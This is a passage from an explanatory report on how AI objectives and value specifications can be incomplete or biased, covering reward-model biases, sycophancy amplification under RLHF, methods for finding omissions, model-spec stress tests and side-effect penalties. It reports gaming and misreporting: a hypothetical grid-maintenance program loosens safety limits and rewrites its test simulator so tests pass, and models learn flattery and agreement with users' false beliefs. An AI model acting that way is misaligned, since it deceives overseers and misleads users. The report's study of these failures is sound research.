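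Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, an absurd explanation adds 20 bits and the sensible one adds 300 (illustrative figures). If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the absurd explanation starts out 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one (an 85-digit number). Both predict her behaviour perfectly, so no observation of it will change those odds.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting running time as well as length doesn't fix the rule. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple doesn't fix it either, because each of the absurd explanations has at least one extremely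 simple part.

### Assumptions that would choose

A normative assumption could decide between the explanations. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. The most common one in research on learning from behaviour is that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. The robot that started to spare the vase after watching two walks round it used a version of this assumption, that people choose the better route nine times in ten. If it had assumed that they choose the worse route nine times in ten, the same two walks would have cut the probability that the vase matters from one in a thousand to about one in 81,000 (author's own arithmetic).

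Treating all mistakes as random is still too simple, because people also repeat the same mistakes. If the coffee drinker bangs her shin every morning, a machine that treats all mistakes as random will eventually infer that she likes doing it. Some researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to put too little weight on the future. Their machines can then infer a person's biases and preferences together, if the researchers have included the biases that person actually has.

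Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites in this game, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner could tell which aim she had, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented "cards" and "Bob".

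People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. So their result still allows values to be learned from behaviour if someone supplies those assumptions. Anyone inspecting a learned specification has to check the assumptions as well as the data. People may disagree about the assumptions too. The paper cites studies in which judgments of rationality differed between cultures and between individuals, and even changed when the same person heard an argument.

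### What reward models give credit for

Companies that train language models rely on an assumption of this kind. They train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a program usually trained on a large collection of human choices between two answers to the same question. The standard method assumes that the larger the difference in quality between two answers, the more often people pick the better one. If people also tend to pick the longer or more flattering answer, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to length and flattery.

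Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether models that judge answers overvalue five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to a hundred questions, exaggerating that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, as did four reward models and three commercial language models. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The strength of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so on these pairs the reward model was rewarding features that people mildly disliked.

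The test needed human votes because a score's response to a feature doesn't by itself show whether the feature is spurious. The models favoured the answer formatted as a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and reward models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of those cases. The models favoured the longer answer in only 60.1 per cent of cases, yet they disagreed with people more often.

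Newer reward models have some of these faults and some new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. It used school mathematics questions, for which a correct answer stays correct when padded. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long, averaging 477 words. The oldest model favoured padding. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, had acquired the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

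To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model got right on its own, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Their scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. This correlation was only about 0.1 on average, but its magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and writing style.

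Training can turn a small preference of this sort into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimisation makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if its existing answers that agree score higher on average than those that correct the user. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with the mistake, and agreement earns one extra point. With the exponential weighting from Cross and colleagues' model, the share of such answers rises to 40 per cent when k, the strength of optimisation, is 1 and to 83 per cent when k is 3 (author's arithmetic). If none of the model's answers agreed with the mistake at the start, the share would stay at zero.

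### Removing a spurious item

An inspector who finds a spurious item in a written formula can simply delete it. Removing one from a reward model is harder, because the item isn't stored separately and may be entangled with something valuable. Fein and colleagues removed much of the preference about length by erasing one direction in the model's internal activity, which lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The same technique failed for flattery, because it couldn't make the reward models favour agreement with users less often when the users were wrong without also doing so when they were right, or causing some other damage.

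Deleting one item can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The heaviest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale up to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had neither effect. One likely reason is that the penalty pushes the model to drop phrases such as "I'm not sure", and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

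Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether such a repair has worked, even if the auditor knows the true value of every answer in the set. Training against the repaired reward model produces different answers, and the damage may appear only in those. They surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to establish success. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train or select answers, then measuring both the true quality of those answers and the other suspect features in them. They write that even this certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel".

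### How much unimportant content to check

A spurious item can matter even when its weight is small. Suppose a reward model scores an answer's quality from 0 to 10, then adds 0.01 points per word. A 50-word difference in length changes the score by only half a point, so an inspector who compared answers of similar length might never notice the effect. But a 2,000-word answer of quality 4 scores 24, while a 500-word answer of quality 8 scores 13. A system that can write at any length will therefore learn to pad its answers.

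If a score equals true value plus a spurious item, the true value of the highest-scoring choice can fall short of the best available by at most the item's weight multiplied by the range over which the system can vary it. In a kitchen where an apple is either present or absent and its presence is worth 0.2 points, counting the apple can reduce the true value of the choice by at most 0.2 points. For answers of between 500 and 600 words, the preference for length can reduce it by at most one point. Over a range of 1,500 words the limit is 15 points, which is more than the whole scale of quality (author's own derivation).

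An inspector can therefore leave an item unchecked if she knows its weight times its range is smaller than the loss she is prepared to accept. If she leaves several items unchecked, she has to add these products together and compare the total with that loss, as with small omitted preferences. Items that the system can increase indefinitely need checking however small their weight.

Someone checking a written formula can read off the items and their weights. With a reward model, she has to guess what to test, and researchers have guessed differently. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with seven categories, including authority, beauty and sentiment. Only two of the seven, length and flattery, also appear by name among the five that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies another five, including the number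 of paragraphs.

Spurious items are easier to find than omissions in one respect, because they affect the score. If someone checking the specification adds an apple to the kitchen and the score changes, she can ask the user whether the apple should count. If she breaks the vase and the score stays the same, the result gives her no reason to ask about it, and she will learn that the vase matters only if she or the user thinks to mention it.

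## How to search for omissions, and when to stop

An inspector can search for omissions like the vase before anyone mentions them. She can ask people questions that draw out what is missing, alter the system and see whether its score changes, study the corrections people make to it, and look for cases where a written specification gives no clear answer. These methods tend to find different omissions, so she has reason to use more than one.

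### Asking for two situations

The most direct question follows from the definition of completeness. The inspector gives the user a card showing all that the coffee robot's formula records about a delivery, which is whether the coffee arrived and how many minutes it took. She then asks for two deliveries that would produce the same card, one clearly worse than the other. The user might describe two three-minute deliveries, in one of which the robot broke the vase. One such pair shows that the formula is incomplete and points to what it omits.

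Asking the user to describe whole situations can reveal things that asking "what else matters to you?" would not, because some attributes matter only in combination. Few people would list fasting as something they care about, but a user asked for situations may well remember the morning of her operation, when fasting matters.

The inspector has to check each pair, because if the bad delivery was also late, the card already distinguishes the two and the pair is no evidence of an omission. She should also trust the user's verdict more than the user's stated reason, since the men in the photograph experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made. If the user says the noise made the crash upsetting, the inspector can ask about an equally loud delivery that broke nothing.

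When asked what a specification leaves out, people tend to name things that have already gone wrong. A different prompt may elicit answers closer to what a search for high scores would produce: "The robot got full marks for a year and you sent it back to the shop. What had it been doing?"

However the question is worded, asking a panel reveals an omission only if somebody thinks of it. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a flatmate's nut allergy, and they think independently, at least one member of a panel of 60 will raise it about 95 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same panel will raise it only about 6 per cent of the time (own calculation). If a genetic trait made a drug harmful, no panel would have raised the trait before anyone had discovered it.

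### Asking what to add to the list

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has tested a list of human values by inviting people to add to it. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) sorts values by the goals behind them into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz assessed this theory with evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. Finding a comprehensive set was one of the four aims of his earlier work in 20 countries, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992).

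In his surveys, Schwartz asks people to rate how important specific items, such as wealth or social justice, are as guiding principles in their lives. He then maps the items so that those with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. Items that express the same basic value should occupy one region of the map, and a value missing from his theory might show up as a new region.

To look for a missing value, local researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered in their culture and that they thought Schwartz's survey might lack. They assigned each item in advance to whichever of the ten values it seemed to express. The added items correlated with the core items of those values, as predicted, and no eleventh value appeared. Schwartz counts this as evidence that the list is comprehensive, but accepts that nobody can test this definitively.

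The test had some force because the predictions could have failed and people from many cultures chose the additions. But those people were researchers, who may overlook things that matter to people unlike them.

A more serious limitation for the inspector is that the test depends on correlations between people's ratings, and two values can be correlated in ratings without being correlated in the outcomes a machine produces. Suppose the people who care most about their vases also care most about quiet. On a map of ratings, "intact vases" and "quiet" would lie side by side, and a psychologist could reasonably treat them as one value. But a robot whose formula included only quiet would still break a vase if it could do so quietly.

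The test also looked for values that people share across cultures. Schwartz considered spirituality as a further basic value but left it out because its meaning wasn't consistent across cultures. Leaving it out may be right for a theory of universal values, but a specification for a religious household could be badly incomplete without it.

A list of values can also be too coarse. It can have a heading for everything people care about and still not distinguish a thriving forest from a felled one. Schwartz's universalism, for example, covers both the welfare of all people and the protection of nature. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones, which separate the two.

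### Altering the system and checking again

Engineers who verify chips can look for omissions in a specification without having to imagine what is missing. In model checking, a program examines every state that a model of the chip can reach and checks whether the chip satisfies its specification. A chip can pass because the specification requires too little, so *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003) raises the question "do more properties need to be checked?"

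Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, start with a system that satisfies its specification, change the value of one signal in one state, and run the check again. The specification covers that signal in that state if the altered system fails, and doesn't depend on it there if the system still passes. The engineer repeats this for each signal and state, or fixes a control signal at 0 or 1 throughout the circuit. She changes only signals that the system controls, because the inputs come from the environment.

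*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a program that searches a sorted list. Its specification requires only that the program never read beyond either end of the list. The program passes verification, but it would also pass if its final lines were changed to return the wrong answer every time. A coverage check finds those lines because changing them doesn't affect whether the program passes.

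Chockler and colleagues explain that an uncovered part may mean either that the specification is incomplete or that the system contains something redundant. The same ambiguity arises in the household, where the robot's score stays the same both when the vase breaks and when the mug changes colour. The check therefore gives the inspector a list of questions that only the user can answer.

The inspector can do the same with a reward model by changing one fact at a time in a written answer and recording which changes don't affect the score.

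She would still learn only about changes to what is already there. Suppose the robot's design happens to make it take the detour every day. It has never broken a vase, so nothing in its record would prompt anyone to ask whether the formula permits it to. An approach by Katz and colleagues, which Chockler and colleagues describe, addresses this by constructing the most permissive system the specification would accept and comparing it with the real one. Any behaviour found only in the permissive system is something the specification allows but the real system never does, such as the coffee robot driving through the vase.

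The drawback is that the list is long. Chockler and colleagues consider the approach too strict, because a system passes only if it behaves exactly like the permissive system, and a good specification leaves details open. If the kitchen robot always uses the blue mug, for example, the approach would flag the formula for allowing a red one.

Running time used to be another obstacle, because the simplest method runs a full check for every alteration. Tomb and Joshi's tool instead records which parts of a program and its specification the proof used, and treats the rest as uncovered. On four collections of industrial code, this added between 20 and 73 per cent to total verification time, although the change for a typical proof was at most 6 per cent. The tool produced 707 warnings, about three quarters of them about redundant assumptions or assertions (this report's calculation). These warnings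 concern faults in what the specification contains, so they are closer to spurious items than to omissions. The tool highlights unconstrained code, which the published counts don't include. Tomb and Joshi add that the tool can miss real gaps, because the recorded list of used parts may include some that the proof didn't need.

None of these checks can reveal the flatmate's allergy if nobody put it in the model. Chockler and colleagues observe that the designer often writes the specification, so a behaviour missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

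### Corrections that nothing on the list explains

People also reveal what is missing when they interfere with a machine. The robot described earlier, whose pool of functions contained only the original formula, treated every walk round the vase as a human mistake. But if people choose the better route nine times in ten, the chance of ten such mistakes in a row is one in ten billion (author's own arithmetic). At that point it is more reasonable to suspect that the pool is missing a function than that the user keeps making mistakes.

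Andreea Bobu and colleagues built this inference into robots in 2020. A person pushes a robot arm to correct its path, and the robot looks for weights on its listed features that would explain the push. If even the best weights explain it poorly, the robot treats this as a sign that its list is missing a feature, and changes its weights very little. In 2021 they added a way to teach the robot the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to positions where it is weaker. The robot fits a function to these movements, adds it to the list, and then learns its weight.

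In 2024, a group that included Bobu used a language model to suggest which missing feature might explain behaviour that the existing list could not. Merker and colleagues' more recent method adjusts only the weights and does not search for omissions.

The main weakness is that the robot can attribute the corrections to the wrong attribute on its list. Every time the user steers the robot away from the vase, the trip takes four minutes instead of three. If the robot is free to change the weight on time, it may conclude that she likes slow deliveries. That explanation fits all her corrections, so the robot has no sign that an attribute is missing. The designer could test the explanation by having the robot propose a slow route that goes through the vase. If the user corrects that route too, a liking for slowness can't be the reason for her corrections.

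False alarms are also possible. No reasonable value explains why a person bangs her shin every morning, so the robot might look for a feature that makes bruises desirable.

Corrections reveal an omission only if someone notices the problem in time to correct it. The user can't push the robot away from a vase it breaks while she is at work, or correct a slow leak behind the wall. Corrections also come too late for harms that happen once and can't be undone.

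### Stress-testing a written specification

A written specification for a language model may contain dozens of principles in ordinary English, and its gaps often appear where two of them conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that other researchers had extracted from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict.

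In one resulting request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. To make the choices harder, the researchers also created versions of each request in which the user clearly favoured one side. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, a language model wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes the value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and then placed the twelve answers on that scale. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the two values' figures. To illustrate with made-up scores, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which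 guarantees that at least two models differ by three points or more.

The idea is that an unclear specification leads to inconsistent training, which lets models settle the conflict in different ways. In a subset of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, using five OpenAI models trained to follow the company's Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the April 2025 version.

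| Scenarios (1,000 in each sample) | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

A "fail" in the table includes answers that the judges found ambiguous. A thousand scenarios from the bottom row should include about 51 in which all five models fail, compared with 11 in a random thousand. The researchers argue that if five varied answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with restrictions on risky information, so both helping and refusing broke a rule.

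That argument is plausible but indirect, because five models could also fail through poor training. Most of the faults the researchers found are unclear trade-offs between principles already on the list. Some scenarios came closer to revealing omissions. In one, a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect himself. The judges passed them all because the specification did not distinguish the more helpful refusals from the bare ones. The researchers also found that some models expressed "business effectiveness" up to 4.5 times as often as others, and they suspect that developers have given such values little thought.

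The judges often disagreed. One flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers and another flagged 35.5 per cent of the same set. Any two of the three judges agreed on between about 68 and 77 per cent of answers. One dispute concerned a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parents' request. OpenAI's o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because omitting established theories made it inaccurate. Disagreements like this show where the text needs a clearer rule, but they make the failure rates in the table less certain.

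Disagreement between models can't reveal a gap that they all fill in the same way. If all twelve ignored the vase, their standard deviation would be zero. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers read this as a violation of the Model Spec, under which models should present any point on the spectrum of opinion.

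The scenarios had gaps too. The catalogue contained only values that Claude models had expressed. The method combined values only in pairs, so it would miss many conflicts that need three. Safety measures blocked many requests to write scenarios about dangerous biology and chemistry, which left the highest-risk cases under-represented.

The companies that write these documents don't rely on the listed rules alone. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that its objectives can conflict and that the document balances them through a chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the goals in the document's preamble are not direct instructions. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. A model is supposed to follow the Spec together with the applicable instructions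 from OpenAI, developers and users. This suggests that a model that finds a gap should look to what those people want rather than work out for itself what would be best for the world.

Anthropic gives Claude more room for interpretation in the constitution it published in January 2026. It acknowledges that the document leaves many questions open and that parts of it may later look seriously mistaken. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by the text, the reasons given for it and the company's broader intentions.

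Neither approach treats the written list as complete, so something missing from the text isn't necessarily missing from the whole specification. An inspector also has to see how the model handles the missing item. Worked examples in the text help with this only if they are difficult enough. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the main general flaw in the document's handling of the chain of command is that its examples are often set in the "most convenient world", where the right answer is easy to reach.

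### When to stop

Each of these searches could continue indefinitely, but what a search has found so far gives some idea of what it would find if it continued. Suppose the inspector has collected 200 concerns from users and sorted them into kinds, such as noise, breakages and spills. Twelve of the concerns belong to kinds that only one person raised. The Good-Turing estimate (Good, 1953) puts the chance that the next concern will be of a new kind at 12/200, or 6 per cent.

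This is because a concern set aside from the 200 would be new to the other 199 only if it was one of the 12 that were raised once. A concern chosen at random therefore has a 12 in 200 chance of being new to the rest, and the 201st has about the same chance of being new to the first 200.

The inspector can turn this into a rule by deciding in advance what chance she will accept. If she wants it below 1 per cent, she continues until kinds raised only once make up less than 1 per cent of all concerns. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small, since another 200 users could easily have produced 8 or 16 such concerns instead of 12. For a firmer check, she can stop adding to the list and collect another 299 concerns. If at least 1 per cent of concerns are of kinds not on the list, the chance that none of the 299 is new is less than 5 per cent (author's own arithmetic).

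The estimate depends on how she sorts the concerns. If she merges "motor noise", "beeping" and "clattering cups" into "noise", three concerns that were each raised once become one concern raised three times, and the estimate falls from 6 to 4.5 per cent with no new answers. She should therefore group concerns by whether one addition to the specification would deal with all of them. The estimate also applies only to similar people answering the same question.

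Comparing two separate searches gives an estimate of how many omissions both missed. Suppose interviews reveal 20 omissions and a study of corrections reveals 15, with 10 in common. The study of corrections found half of what the interviews found. If it also found half of all omissions, there are 30 in total, and the two searches together have found 25 of them. This assumes that an omission found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Both searches usually find the conspicuous omissions, so the estimate is too low. The same problem would affect a comparison between two language models trained on similar text.

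The Good-Turing estimate is based on how often people raise each concern, not on how much harm it could prevent, so a small chance of hearing something new doesn't mean that little of importance is missing. A concern that one person in a thousand would raise has an 82 per cent chance of going unmentioned in 200 reports (author's own arithmetic). If that concern is the nut allergy, it may matter more than all the noise complaints combined.

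People also tend not to mention what they have never had to worry about. None of the 200 users is likely to say that the kitchen should contain enough oxygen to breathe, since no coffee machine has ever threatened it. If a very capable system could gain a point by using up the oxygen, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would apply to oxygen as it does to any other unlisted attribute. The inspector can partly allow for this by asking separately about severe harms and setting a stricter limit for new concerns of that kind. She can also go through what the system can physically change, which doesn't depend on anyone having complained.

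### Whether a search could finish

The search for omissions might be too large for even a patient inspector to finish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the designer of a sufficiently capable system would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information. They consider objectives that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment and that score only outcomes, not the actions that produce them.

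One of their examples is a program that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks once she had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

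Their first theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that the system's objective must contain about the designer's true values:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(t, b), where D(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here t is the threshold below which a result counts as catastrophic. The baseline, b, is based on how well a capable system would do, by the designer's true values, if its objective were chosen without any knowledge of those values or of the environment. It equals the average result plus half the standard deviation. D measures how much information it takes to reach t from a baseline of b. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

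Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the highest attainability, p, is one in a million. D is then about 2.33 bits, and dividing it by p gives about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes (author's own arithmetic).

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simplified case in which every outcome is worth either 1 or 0. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is worth 1, and all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will be reachable, and the designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which. The system will then pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For its pick to be worth 0.5 on average, the objective has to give the top score to an outcome worth 1 in about half the groups. This takes about 2.33 bits for each group, and information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer needs about 2.33 million bits in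 total.

The result with these numbers, 291 kilobytes, is manageable. It is about the size of a 50,000-word text file, and companies already train models on far more human writing than that. But it is only a minimum, so more may be needed.

The minimum rises in proportion as attainability falls, to 291 megabytes at one in a billion and 291 gigabytes at one in a trillion. The baseline has a much weaker effect. With attainability back at one in a million, reducing the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million slightly less than quadruples the minimum (author's own arithmetic).

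Marklund and colleagues reach far higher figures for a program that writes and runs software. They treat each outcome as a record of everything the program will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. They suggest that the designer would need to list millions or billions of these alternatives. But specifying one particular outcome can take far more information than identifying some acceptable one. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, fewer than seven bits are enough to identify one, however long the full record is. With the threshold at 0.5, the theorem gives a terabyte per alternative only if the baseline is a decimal with almost five trillion zeros after the point (author's own arithmetic).

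Such a baseline isn't absurd, since almost every possible sequence of camera images is meaningless static, and a world rearranged to produce a random one would probably be terrible. But one short instruction, such as "keep the world looking roughly as it does now", would exclude nearly all of those sequences. The theorem rules out such shortcuts by assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that it is bad to break the vase on Monday doesn't help predict whether it is bad to break it on Tuesday.

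Human values don't seem to be like that. The kitchen with twenty yes-or-no attributes has 1,048,576 possible situations, about as many as there are groups in the simplified case. If the values of these situations were unrelated, the designer would have to deal with each one separately. But if value is a sum of twenty weights, each stored in 16 bits, then 320 bits are enough to determine the value of every situation (author's own arithmetic). Particularists would deny that values are this orderly, but even they learn from one case what to look for in the next.

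Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the assumption. It divides outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell that is easiest to reach. If that chance is one in a hundred for a capable system, the minimum is only about 233 bits, or 29 bytes (this report's calculation).

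They doubt that this solves the designer's problem. They suggest it is natural for similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the result of each action is certain, and a system can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the minimum stays as high as before.

The minimum of about 2,300 bits depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose instead that a cell contains a thousand outcomes, each independently reachable in one environment in a thousand. The system can then reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time. If no cell is easier to reach, the minimum falls to fewer than four bits (author's own arithmetic). Real outcomes probably lie somewhere between these cases. If the kitchen has no working kettle, the robot can't reach any outcome with hot coffee, but if one mug is missing,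 it can use another. The theorems don't show where any actual system falls between the two cases, so the inspector can't use them to judge whether her search is hopeless.

They do show that she can avoid specifying values one outcome at a time only if she can generalise correctly from the cases she has examined to those she hasn't, including the strange ones that a capable system would seek out. An error in how she groups cases would then affect every outcome in the group.

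The theorems also assume that the designer specifies everything in advance. Besides limiting the system's capabilities, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting it keep learning what people want while it operates, by accepting feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer could then answer questions about the kitchen the robot is in instead of preparing for a million kitchens, provided the robot asks before it does damage, such as driving through the vase.

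## What the system should do about matters nobody listed

An inspector could check the default, the one rule for everything the specification leaves out, instead of searching for every omission. If the coffee robot reliably left alone whatever its formula omitted, the inspector might never need to know about the vase. Researchers have proposed several defaults that can greatly reduce the checking, but each works only if a further assumption about the unlisted attributes holds.

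### Leaving unlisted things as they are

The simplest default is to change nothing that isn't on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model of competing goods if the robot keeps every unlisted attribute at its starting value. The robot's score must also give the true value of the listed attributes when the unlisted ones are at their starting values. Every situation the robot can reach then has a score equal to its true value, so any increase in the score is an equal increase in true value.

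In effect, the default makes an incomplete specification complete for the situations the robot could bring about from a given starting point. No two of these situations differ in an unlisted attribute, so any two that agree on every listed attribute are the same situation, and the inspector has no pairs left to compare.

The drawback is that the system may be unable to do anything useful. In the content-recommendation example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and their squares could sum to at most 100. They already sum to 100, so a system that may change only revenue and engagement cannot raise utility above 16, although 20 is possible. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 instead, the system could have raised the other two to 5 and reached the best state (author's own arithmetic).

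Programmers use a similar default. A specification for a routine that sorts a list of names says that the names must end up in order, but it would be impractical to list everything in the computer's memory that the routine must not alter, such as the calendar and the address book. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer instead writes a "modifies" clause that names the objects a routine may change. The verifier rejects the routine unless it can prove that the routine changes no other existing object. This one clause therefore covers every object it doesn't name, including those that programmers add years later.

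This is a practical answer to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing all of it. The answer works for programs because the verifier can examine every instruction that writes to memory, but it covers only memory. A routine can obey its "modifies" clause and still run for a week or drain the battery. No verifier can examine everything a robot does to a kitchen, and the robot can't protect a vase if its model of the room doesn't record whether the vase is broken.

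The default also doesn't help the user who is fasting before an operation. The robot didn't cause the fast and won't end it, so it obeys the rule when it brings her coffee. But the formula still awards ten points for coffee, which is wrong while she is fasting. The second of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions excludes this case, because it requires the score to be right for the unlisted attributes as they are now. An inspector who relies on the default no longer has to ask whether changing an unlisted attribute would be bad, but she still has to ask whether any of them, in its present state, alters the value of something on the list.

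### Penalising side effects

A strict ban on side effects would stop the robot from making coffee at all, because that uses up the beans. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make the same point with an omelette, which nobody can cook without breaking eggs. They replace the ban with a penalty:

reward for the task − β × deviation from a baseline.

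The baseline is a situation to compare the present one with, and β sets how heavily to penalize deviations from it. If β is well chosen, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

Choosing a baseline is difficult. An agent that compares everything with the starting situation, which seems the natural baseline, may prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Such an agent takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the starting situation can't be restored.

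The agent could instead compare the present with what would have happened if it had done nothing all along. It then leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

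Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes both problems, provided the agent also looks ahead for delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a conveyor belt. The baseline still depends on what doing nothing would lead to. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

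The penalty also depends on how deviation from the baseline is measured. One simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so once an agent has broken one of a hundred vases, it has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead measures the share of all situations that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Suppose the only irreversible change a robot can make in a kitchen is to break any of three vases, which gives eight possible situations. While all the vases are intact, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach four, so the penalty is a half. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so the penalty is seven eighths (author's own arithmetic).

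The same method shows how the coffee robot would behave. If the irreversible facts are whether the beans are used up and whether the vase is broken, the detour has a deviation of 0.5 because it uses the beans, and the short route has a deviation of 0.75 because it also breaks the vase. The robot's totals are then 6 − 0.5β for the detour, 7 − 0.75β for the short route and zero for staying put. It takes the detour only if β is between 4 and 12. Below that range it takes the short route and breaks the vase, and above it the robot stays put and the household gets no coffee.

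Now suppose the detour also means tearing an old newspaper on the floor (author's own example). Each route then makes two irreversible changes. The measure treats the newspaper and the heirloom alike, so the penalties are equal, and no value of β makes the robot prefer the detour. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some situations more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. But then somebody has to supply the information that vases matter more than newspapers, and the default was meant to make that unnecessary.

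*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) measures deviation differently. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares how well it could pursue the goal after a given action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling factor. Suppose the robot could score 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and breaking the vase would reduce the 8 to 3. The total change is 5, so if the scaling factor is the original total of 24, the penalty is about 0.21.

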